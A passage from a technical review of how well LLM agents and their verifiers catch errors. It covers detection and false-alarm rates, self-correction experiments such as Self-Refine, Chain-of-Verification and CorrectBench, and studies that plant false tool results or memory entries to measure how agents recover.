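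*Youden's J* is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, here 0.61 − 0.10 = 0.51. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that flags correct and wrong results equally often has J = 0. Because J doesn't depend on p, it allows a fair comparison of verifiers tested on different agents but can't be used to determine whether a check will raise accuracy.

J is useful mainly for guarding against misleadingly high detection rates. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a formation energy when repeated samples from the model disagreed. Where the software could extract the values, detection rose from 19% to about 94%. But for Claude Sonnet 5, the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, so its J was close to zero. Across the models, the error rate stayed flat or got worse. The second detector also supplied no database value, and only 46% of the flagged results were correct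 after the model tried again.

### Repeated verdicts in a loop

In a loop like that of OctoTools, the verifier checks after every tool call whether the memory is complete. A task that needs six tool results therefore has five points at which the agent could stop too early. If each of those checks has a 0.1 probability of wrongly passing the memory as complete, the agent gets through all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs and stops early in the other 41%. Keeping early stops below 5% of runs would require an error rate of about 1% per check.

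This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. But the verifier rereads mostly the same memory each time, so if it notices a gap once, it will probably notice it again. Aksu's law for chains of steps gives limits on the chance of an early stop without assuming independence. The chance is 10% if the verifier's mistakes always fall on the same runs, and 50% if no two fall on the same run. The chance of a mistake is also unlikely to stay at 10% from check to check, because a memory with five of six facts looks more complete than a memory with one.

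Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if revision is repeated and the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to a limit that does not depend on where it started. In the notation used here, the limit is d·r / (d·r + f·b), the break-even accuracy at which gains and losses cancel. With the example rates, five rounds would take one agent from 31% up to 79% and another from 95% down to 87%.

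The predicted curves closely matched the results of five rounds of re-asking on eight models and eight datasets, all now old. Constant rates are still a strong assumption for an agent, because the errors left after one round are likely to be those the verifier tends to miss. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes, including some with a different model, and found almost no further gain in information after the first revision.

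### Several checks on one result

If three checks each miss 39% of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss a given error with probability 0.39³, or about 6%. Three passes would then raise pass reliability for the agent with p = 0.31 from 51% to 85%. If the checks all miss the same errors, together they still miss 39%, and pass reliability would stay at 51% even after three passes.

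Real checks fall in between. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models them by dividing errors into those the verifier can detect and a fixed blind region it never flags. In its synthetic study, 33.4% of queries started with a blind error and 10.3% with a detectable one. If 30 of every 100 errors are blind, repeating the check can never bring the misses below 30. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly concludes that adding more critics with the same blind spot cannot reduce errors below a certain level. Going lower requires a different source of evidence, either a tool or a formal check.

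Even independent checks involve a trade-off, which depends on how the agent combines them. If the agent revises after any one of three checks raises a flag, false alarms rise from 10% to 27% and the break-even accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.77. If it requires two flags, detection rises only slightly, to 66%, but false alarms drop to about 3% and the break-even accuracy rises to 0.96. The majority rule would therefore suit a strong agent, while a weak one could act on any flag. The figures for both rules are best cases because they assume that the checks err independently.

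### What a verifier can learn from the memory alone

A verifier given only the memory can use gaps, contradictions and its own training to find errors, but it can't tell a plausible false entry from a true one. If the agent in the census example stored 81,000 instead of 84,000, its memory could be identical to a correct memory of a city that really had 81,000 people. The verifier receives the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to flag either one. For pairs like this, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate and J is zero, regardless of the prompt.

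*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this limit for agents that write their own tests. Applied to memories, the limit depends on how much the memories that come with a right result differ from those that come with a wrong one. The *total variation distance* between these two groups is the most that the probability of any set of memories can differ between them. A verifier in effect chooses a set of memories to flag. Its detection rate is the probability of that set in the wrong-result group, and its false alarm rate is the probability in the right-result group. J is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so it can't exceed the total variation distance.

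For example, suppose 30% of faulty memories contain a visible contradiction and the other 70% look exactly like sound ones. The best possible J is then 0.3. A stricter verifier could raise its detection rate to 65% by also flagging half of the memories with no visible contradiction, but it would then flag half of the sound memories too.

Asking more models to read the same memory doesn't remove this limit. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, to show that reports produced solely from one body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the truth than that evidence does.

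The argument is limited in scope because the first reading of a memory rarely extracts everything in it, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* explicitly allows for later readings to extract more. For instance, a second reading may catch a miscopied number if the original tool result is still in memory.

For some tasks, the question contains all the information needed to check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* includes logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one is straightforward. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 97% to 100% when it revised its own answers, and none of its correct answers became wrong. An agent adding up figures already in memory similarly has what it needs to check the total.

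The verifier's training also gives it information that did not come from the memory. That information may even include the right census figure, but it lacks the facts that agents most need tools to find. Polat and colleagues found formula errors in none of the answers about well-known compounds and in 58% of those about recent ones. When they had models criticise their own formation energies without a database, the models corrected 35 wrong values and made 55 correct ones wrong.

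Finally, the limit does not apply when a verifier sends the agent back for new evidence about a doubtful result. Guo and colleagues add that a new signal helps only to the extent that it makes right and wrong results easier to tell apart. For example, if a catalogue fails to apply one of the filters in a query, repeating the query would only return the same wrong count.

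## Experiments on self-correction without new evidence

Most evidence on whether a model can find its own mistakes comes from experiments in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer without tools, and answers again. Researchers then compare its accuracy before and after the review. These experiments don't involve agent memory, but a verifier prompt relies on the same ability to tell good work from bad.

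### Early gains and what explained them

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested a method in which one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, for up to four rounds. It reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gains were especially large where people or GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was better. On grade-school mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was that "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The mathematics gains rose above 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the main obstacle was detecting errors.

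In *Reflexion* (2023), the model receives a success or failure signal after each attempt, writes a lesson based on it and reads that lesson before trying again. Success rose by 22 points on household tasks in a text-based game, by 20% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and by up to 11% on programming problems. But the signals came from the game, executed code or, on HotpotQA, a comparison with the correct answer, so none of these gains is evidence of intrinsic self-correction.

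Huang and colleagues tested how much such signals matter. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the answer key to stop the process once the answer was correct, so correct answers were never revised. In the other, the model had to determine whether to keep its answer without the key.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
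|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key can produce large gains without any skill at correction. The commonsense questions have five options. A program that started at 75.8% accuracy and picked at random from the untried options whenever the key marked its answer wrong would reach about 88% after two rounds, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

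Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 with three wordings of the request for feedback, and accuracy fell with every wording.

They found two other sources of apparent gains. One was extra computation. When several copies of a model debated their answers, accuracy on grade-school mathematics reached 83.0% with nine responses per question, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other was a weak first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With a better first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising it with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%.

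Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables a model to correct itself on general tasks. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after training on large amounts of correction data, or on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable feedback, but struggled to produce that feedback themselves.

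The survey also questions some comparisons that use outside evidence. A method called RARR searches the web to correct an answer the model wrote without searching. The model could have searched before answering, so any gain in accuracy may come from the search rather than the review.

### Checking one claim at a time

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) makes the best early case for intrinsic checking. It tests the Chain-of-Verification method mainly on Llama 65B. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and it omits her from the final list.

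This works because models often get a fact wrong in a longer answer but right when asked about it separately. On questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The best version raised the share of correct names to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third, which matters if the user needs a complete list.

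Two design choices made the check more effective. Hiding the draft while the model answered the verification questions raised a score for factual accuracy on biographies from 60.8 to 63.7, and adding a step that explicitly compared the new answers with the draft raised it to 71.4. Asking open questions also helped. On a harder set of list questions, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. The verifier prompt in OctoTools makes neither choice, since it shows the model the whole memory and requires it to end with "True" or "False".

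Chain-of-Verification draws only on what the model learned in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields. In the biography test, a system with web search was still more accurate than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

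### CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a comparison of 11 correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. Some methods are intrinsic, some use outside evidence and some require extra training. The baselines are a plain prompt and a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which has the model reason step by step. The table gives the average change across nine models for the methods tested on all seven sets. It lists GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, separately.

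| Method | Uses outside evidence | Change on GPQA, in points | Mean change on the other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | No | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| RCI (criticise, then revise) | No | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | +18.9 | +4.2 |
| RARR | Yes | +18.3 | +4.3 |
| RATT (revise drafts using retrieved pages) | Yes | +7.3 | +2.4 |

The gains on GPQA are hard to trust because the plain prompt scored 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Many first answers may have been in a format the scoring software could not read, in which case a second prompt could raise the score without correcting any reasoning.

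On the other six sets, Chain-of-Verification did about as well as RARR, which had web search. Intrinsic checking therefore did better here than the results of Huang and colleagues would suggest. This also fits the idea that the form of the check matters, because RCI's open-ended criticism gained nothing. But Tie and colleagues report no majority vote over several answers, the low-compute alternative that beat debate in the earlier tests. They also call chain-of-thought a competitive baseline, although its average was below the plain prompt's on five of the seven sets.

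Reflexion lost an average of 13.8 points on five datasets without tools and gained 5.2 with them. The published example of a Reflexion run includes the message "Answer is CORRECT" after the model submits its answer. If other runs worked the same way, some of the gain may have come from the answer key. The results for trained methods are also hard to interpret. Tie and colleagues compare four different trained models with the same baseline, so a better starting model could look like better correction.

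In one part of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Chain-of-Verification on a collection of right and wrong answers, which seem to have come from several models. It fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and broke 7.5% of the right ones. At those rates, correction breaks even when about 84% of the original answers are right. RARR fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%, so it breaks even at about 91%. Either method would probably lower the accuracy of an agent that is already right 95% of the time.

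### Do stronger models fix fewer of their errors?

Li gave three models 500 grade-school mathematics problems each and separately tested whether they could notice that a solution was wrong, find the faulty step and produce a correct solution. The main result was that the strongest model, DeepSeek, fixed the smallest share of its errors. It fixed five of 30, while GPT-3.5, which had 66% accuracy, fixed 45 of 168.

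Li's 95% confidence intervals are 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5 and 6% to 35% for DeepSeek, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two models. DeepSeek would have closed the gap with three more repairs.

A less prominent result supports the claim better. When Li allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and DeepSeek fixed 20%, and these intervals do not overlap. Three independent attempts at GPT-3.5's one-round rate would fix about 61%, so most of its improvement could come from trying again. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 42%, about twice the actual figure, which suggests that it kept making the same mistakes. Li's definition seems to count the best of the three rounds, which an agent could not pick out because it has no answer key.

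Li's explanation is that a stronger model's errors are deeper. The evidence for this is thin because the models classified their own errors, and a model that misreads a problem may not recognise the mistake.

A more serious limitation for anyone designing a verifier is that Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the false alarm and break rates are unknown. GPT-3.5 identified 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and DeepSeek identified 56.7%, but a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%.

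Li also had the models locate their own errors, then gave them those locations as hints. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell by more than half. DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight, although the paper's abstract describes the hints as harmful to all models. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which error locations improved correction, though it still describes intrinsic self-correction as unreliable. The results probably differ because Li's hints were often wrong. A verifier that flags the wrong memory entry could mislead an agent in the same way.

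### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports experiments on newer models and asks which tasks favour a second look. The logic puzzles in it are the clearest case, because a proposed solution is easy to check against the formula. The other tasks include BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. For two of the five models, the published counts give these repair and break rates:

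| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, open answers | 80.9% → 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
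| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam, multiple choice | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its errors on the puzzles and made no right answers wrong. On the multiple-choice reasoning problems, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy barely moved only because it had few right answers to begin with. Gemini 2.5 Pro's net gain on the expert exam was about two questions, after many changes in both directions.

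To test the explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how easy the answers are to verify. These ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ratings of how much reasoning a problem requires had a correlation of 0.54. Accuracy rose by 10.1 points on counting objects and fell by 4.3 on recommending films, where there is little to check. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which were rated fairly low for verifiability and very high for reasoning. A second attempt at a long chain of reasoning may therefore help even when the answer is not easy to verify.

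Part of the gain on the logic puzzles may also come from a difference between the prompts. The researchers made sure that the second prompt contained no new information about the task, but only the second prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. A fairer test of the second pass would put that instruction in the first prompt too. The study also did not compare self-correction with a vote over several independent attempts.

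Asking a model to reconsider its answer can have the same effect as asking it to change the answer. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find the right words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often, and their scores rose.

### Models that already check while reasoning

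Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often check and revise their work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning and let them continue writing. Many models recovered, including some that weren't trained in long reasoning. Sometimes they pointed out the error, and sometimes they continued with the right value without mentioning it.

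If a model catches its easier mistakes before answering, the errors left for a separate review are fewer and harder to detect. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.1 to 1.4 points on the hard reasoning problems, and why Liu and Meng found little or no gain for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. Models this accurate also have little room to improve, so the scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

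CorrectBench provides weaker evidence here than it appears to. Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain only marginally from extra correction, but they tested correction on just two of these models and gave the others only the baseline prompts. DeepSeek-V3 lost an average of 2.7 points with Chain-of-Verification, excluding GPQA, and gained an average of 3.5 with Self-Refine on five datasets. QwQ-32B started at 20% on programming problems where a much smaller Llama model scored 73%, so its 37-point gain with Chain-of-Verification probably came more from a faulty baseline than from correction.

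*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models, with or without reasoning training, tend to become less accurate once self-correction passes a certain length. Large models may behave differently, but we can't assume that an instruction to check harder will help.

### From checking answers to checking a memory

A model that approves its own faulty mathematics because the steps look reasonable may also, as a memory verifier, approve a faulty memory because the entries look reasonable. The strongest results for self-checking apply best to the completeness check, where the verifier can look for each part of the question separately.

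Checking whether a stored value is true is a different task. In most of these experiments, the model produced the answer from its own knowledge and reasoning, which it could go through again. An agent's memory holds tool results that the model did not generate. The model may be less likely to defend them, but it also cannot work out a city's population by rethinking it.

A false alarm is also likely to do less harm in OctoTools, where it leads to another tool call and the correct entry stays in memory. In the experiments, a model that wrongly doubts a correct answer usually replaces it. GPT-3.5's drop in accuracy from 76% to 42% on the commonsense questions is therefore a poor guide to what a memory verifier would do.

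Repair rates should also differ, since the agent can fetch evidence instead of thinking again. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest adding retrieval to the step that answers the verification questions, and an agent already has the tools for this. If its memory lists a city's population at the first census as 48,000, it could search for the population at that census without including the stored figure. A result of 84,000 would conflict with the one in memory.

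## Experiments that plant errors in tool results and memory

During an agent's ordinary work, nobody knows for certain which entries in its memory are false, so some researchers plant the errors themselves. They alter one tool result or memory entry, leave the rest of the run unchanged, and trace whether the agent stores the false value, notices it, and uses it in the answer.

### How the design works

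In the census example, an experimenter could change the first count in memory from 84,000 to 48,000 and let the agent finish. An answer of 101% would show that the agent used the false count. An answer of 15% would mean that it got the right count some other way, and the log would usually show how.

The experiment also needs a comparison run, because model output is partly random. When Kraishan had agents do the same tasks twice with no fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a planted error may not have caused the failure that follows it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) therefore pairs each altered run with a clean run of the same task. In *MemDoctor*, the comparison run also contains an edit, which reorders the sentences of the same records without changing any fact. Only failures beyond those in the comparison run count as the effect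 of the false edit.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, also hold the earlier steps constant, so every model they compare receives the same error after the same history. They replay a recorded e-commerce workflow up to a chosen point, where the agent receives the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure, and then continues freely.

### Explicit failures

Lu and colleagues tested OctoTools with Qwen2.5-7B by making each tool call return an error message with a fixed probability. Average accuracy on ten tasks was 41.4% with no failures, 39.4% when 10% of calls failed, 40.8% at 20%, 39.8% at 40% and 35.3% at 60%. (The paper's text gives 1.6 points as the largest drop up to the 40% level, but its own table shows a drop of 2.0 points at 10%.)

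An agent that reads an error message can call the tool again. The planted failures were independent, so at a 40% failure rate two consecutive calls would both fail 16% of the time. The planner reads the same error messages as the verifier, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often the verifier asked for another call, so the result is not evidence that the verifier in particular helped.

Accuracy on some tasks also changed more than the average. On medical exam questions, it fell from 76% to 67% when only 10% of calls failed, close to the 66% the model scored without OctoTools. On the GPQA science questions, it fell from 37% to 30%, below the model's 34% without OctoTools. On GAIA-Text, a set of questions that require tools, it rose from 17.2% to 22.8%. Each task had only about 100 questions, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

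Kraishan's agents noticed explicit faults at similar rates, within one percentage point of 91% for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. But they recovered less well from missing tools. After a timeout or a renamed parameter, about 59% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run, close to the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs. After a tool disappeared, only 39.9% did, possibly because the agent had no other way to get the data.

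### Plausible false results

Zhang and colleagues built 167 sets of matched cases from nine workflows and tested ten recent models on them, comparing silent errors with explicit failures. In a silent error, a tool returns a wrong value without reporting a problem. In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, but a profile tool labels the user's interest "blockchain" because one video mentioned fan tokens. The models succeeded roughly half as often with silent errors as with correct values, and every model handled silent errors worse than the matched explicit failures.

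The agents failed at three points. Many did not recognise that the value might be wrong, some recognised it but did not fetch the value again, and some fetched the right value but did not use it in the answer. Zhang and colleagues added a light "State Checker" to prompt more checking. The agents then noticed suspect values and fetched them again more often, but their final success improved only a little.

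A general instruction to check results may not help models detect errors. Kraishan prompted two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They detected 59.6% of silent errors with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Across all the planted faults, the detection rate of reasoning models was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of the non-reasoning versions of the same models, although the reasoning models changed their next action more often.

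Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested a check that the agent could not skip. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems under four policies, for a total of 496 trials. In half the trials, hidden software was set to replace one tool result with a plausible false one, for example by dropping one of the two solutions to a quadratic equation. With no checking policy, both models solved every graded problem in the trials without a planted error. The table gives their accuracy after a false result.

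| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Mandatory reflection before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 29 trials, and for Sonnet the gain from mandatory reflection falls just short of statistical significance.

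The optional checks helped little because the agents rarely used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and ran the alternative calculation in 19 of 55. They often checked in some other way, such as by repeating the computation, but in 31 of these 109 trials they did not check at all. Those 31 trials produced 19 of the 21 wrong answers.

This does not show that reflection is a better verifier than a fresh reviewer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge that their design does not isolate verifier quality, because the policies differ in how often a check happens. A fair comparison would force the agent to use each verifier every time. The agents may also have called a verifier mainly when the error was easy to spot.

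The perfect score for mandatory reflection also depended on easy conditions. The software altered at most one call per trial, so an agent that repeated the call received the true result, which happened in 11 of the 55 mandatory trials. The problems were also simple enough for the models to solve without the tool. But mandatory reflection caused few false alarms. Each model wrongly flagged a correct tool result in one of 31 clean trials, and neither lost accuracy.

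*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) included a further control, in which the agent redid the task without being told to check anything. The agents answered questions about small data tables, and the software altered the first relevant tool result but left the table intact. On 118 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 89% of the time with one attempt. A second attempt that didn't see the first answer raised this to 100%. When the second attempt received the first answer with instructions to verify it, success was 90%, or 97% with an added checklist of things to examine.

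The plain retry worked because later calls returned true data. The automatic scoring probably understated how well the verification prompt worked, since human graders scored it at 100% on a subset of 20 tasks where the software scored it at 80%. But even on that subset, it only equalled the retry. Some of the gains credited to verification in other experiments may therefore come from the second attempt.

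### False entries in memory

Unlike the previous experiments, where the false value came from a tool, *MemDoctor* plants errors in notes that the model itself has written about long conversations containing text and images. Qwen3-VL, a 30-billion-parameter model, kept the notes and answered questions from them. The researchers chose questions that it had answered correctly, then either removed the necessary fact from the notes or replaced it with a plausible wrong value.

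Wrong values led to wrong answers in 45% of 133 cases, compared with 2% after the harmless edit. Removing facts led to wrong answers in 28% of 130 cases, compared with 3%. The table separates the cases by whether the memory still held other evidence for the answer.

| Planted change | Other evidence in memory | Cases | Wrong after the change | Wrong after the harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
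| Wrong value | No | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| Wrong value | Yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |
| Fact removed | No | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Fact removed | Yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |

Overall, the failure rate was 18 points higher with wrong values than with removed facts, but much of this gap comes from the mix of cases. Other evidence survived in 62% of the cases with a removed fact and 44% of those with a wrong value. Where no other evidence survived, the gap was 9 points.

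Nearly all the wrong answers that followed a planted wrong value cited the false record, so a check that compares the answer with memory would not catch them.

*MemDoctor* also tests whether the model can find the fault itself. The model lists the facts each answer needs and looks for them in the retrieved notes, then in its other notes, then in earlier versions of its notes. If they are in none of these, it concludes that it never recorded them. Over up to five rounds, the model identified the stage where the error began in 67% of 247 planted failures and corrected 62% of the answers. But from the second round on, the researchers told it that its earlier answers were wrong. In the first round, without this information, it corrected only 67 of the 247 answers (27%).

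Planted wrong values were especially hard to find. Without feedback, the model found no error in two thirds of these cases. When told that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its own reading of the notes, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer. A verifier in normal use gets no such feedback, so the 67% figure overstates what it could do.

One case shows that the wording of a completeness check can matter. In the original conversation, a well-placed warehouse cut delivery time by 20–40%, but the altered note gave the saving only as "a significant amount". When asked how large the saving was, the model repeated that phrase, and its own review approved the answer because it matched the note. A separate check on whether the note specified *how much* found that the figure was missing, and the system recovered it from the original conversation. A verifier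 that only checks whether the memory covers the topic would probably miss the omission.

The same procedure can also introduce errors. When a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the system applied it without feedback to ordinary questions, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. At those rates, the procedure would lower accuracy for a system that was already right more than about 85% of the time.

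### Checking a record before acting on it

A false record can also lead an agent to do something harmful. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent that keeps notes between tasks. In its main example, an outdated note lists a branch of the code as unprotected, and the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. The study ran 150 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and changed only the one record that mattered in each.

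| State of the record | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with the StateWise check | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the bad record prevented most unsafe actions but barely improved task success, because the agent still lacked the fact it needed. A verifier that can only delete suspicious entries would have the same problem.

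StateWise instead tries to replace the false value before the agent acts. When the agent proposes an action with outside effects, the system removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record matters to the decision. If that record concerns the developer's wishes, the system asks the developer. Otherwise, it looks up the current value with a read-only command. It saves any correction, has the agent make a new plan and checks the new action. If it can't determine the correct value of a record that the action depends on, it stops.

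The outside evidence accounts for most of the benefit. Removing the stage that establishes the current value lowered the success rate by 78.7 points, and the system completed none of the tasks that required an action. The success rate fell by only 2.7 points without the final check of the new action.

Simply telling the agent to look things up was much less effective than StateWise. Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect its workspace and refresh relevant information, without specifying what to inspect. It did so in 105 of 150 cases, but only 42.0% of outcomes were correct and safe, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

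The 93.3% in the main test is higher than the 80.7% the agent achieved with correct records and no check, so some of the gain must come from something other than undoing the planted error, possibly the extra evidence StateWise gathers. The conditions also suited the method, because each case had one defective record, simulated developers answered the questions, and Peng and colleagues supplied software that could look up each kind of fact.

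### How long a planted error lasts

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one error in the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. The error could enter the model's memory, influence the simulated user's next question, or both.

The error faded fairly quickly from the models' ordinary replies. After one turn, it raised the share of replies containing the false claim by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. After 12 turns, the increases were 4 and 7 points. But the error lasted longer in memory, and a direct question about the fact could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. A run of normal-looking steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent's memory is correct.

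The error gradually dropped out when the model rewrote a running summary after each turn, but it stayed when the system kept each turn as a separate entry. A tool-using agent with an append-only log, such as OctoTools, is closer to the second arrangement, although its log covers one task rather than a long conversation.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the error three turns after planting it by restoring the correct memory, the correct conversation, or both. Restoring the memory cut the remaining effect by 70.2%, restoring the conversation by 27.5%, and restoring both by 98.3%. Tool-using agents face a similar problem when they have copied a false value into later commands, as in the OctoTools run where the agent described a chest scan as a brain. Correcting the original entry would leave the copies in place. However, the experiment measured the benefit of a perfect repair, since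 the researchers already knew the correct state.

An uncorrected record can keep causing failures across several tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything between tasks except the stored notes. With a corrupted note, agents completed 1.0% of the later tasks correctly and safely. When StateWise could correct the note during the first task, they completed 92.7%.

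### The pattern by kind of error

These results depend mostly on where the agent can find evidence against the false value. When a tool fails explicitly, the error message provides that evidence, so agents usually notice the failure. If another record or a fresh call would contradict the value, the agent has a good chance of recovering once it sees the contradiction. If nothing the agent can reach contradicts the value, more checking helps very little.

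Tao and Yin tested the last two situations directly by running 24 tasks on public data tables twice each. After seeing a false result, their agents either started again or reviewed their work. When new tool calls returned true data, the agents that started again were correct in 48 of 48 runs, and those that reviewed their work were correct in 47 of 48. When every relevant result was false, neither group was correct in any of its 48 runs.

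Dip and colleagues found the same limit with more models. In their experiments, a faulty service returned the same wrong count every time, and seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Adding a separate model to judge the results, with no outside evidence, only reduced this to 71.7%. Three versions of GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still averaged 70.2% wrong answers without a guard. These results are consistent with the information argument, since the verifier's input looks the same whether the count is right or wrong.

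Evidence against the value is still not enough if the agent ignores it. When the judge received the results of extra queries that exposed the fault, but could only advise the agent, 71.2% of answers were wrong. When the software blocked the results that the judge rejected, the error rate fell to 6.1%. The best version of the guard, which withheld any count that failed the extra queries, reduced it to 1.7%, mostly because the agent then said it could not determine the count.

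Tao and Yin likewise found 101 runs in which an agent made a relevant check but still gave the planted wrong answer. In 78 of these, every follow-up result was also false. In the other 23, at least one follow-up result was unaltered, but it may not have contained enough information to correct the answer.

This suggests that the consistency check in a verifier prompt like the one in OctoTools should help mainly when the memory holds a second source for the same fact. Lu and colleagues planted only explicit failures, so they did not measure how often their verifier would catch a plausible false result.

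### What planted errors cannot show about natural ones

These experiments can be used to estimate how often a verifier detects the kind of error planted. They don't measure pass reliability, the share of passed content that is correct, because that also depends on how often errors occur in normal use, and here the researchers choose how many errors to plant.

The mix of errors is artificial too. When *MemDoctor* traced 394 natural failures of its smaller system, only 18% began when the system wrote a note, the step where most of the memory errors were planted. Another 34% began with retrieval and 38% with the answer itself. *MemDoctor* also kept a planted error only if the original notes gave the right answer and the edited notes, read alone, did not. The failure rates therefore apply to errors already known to affect the answer.

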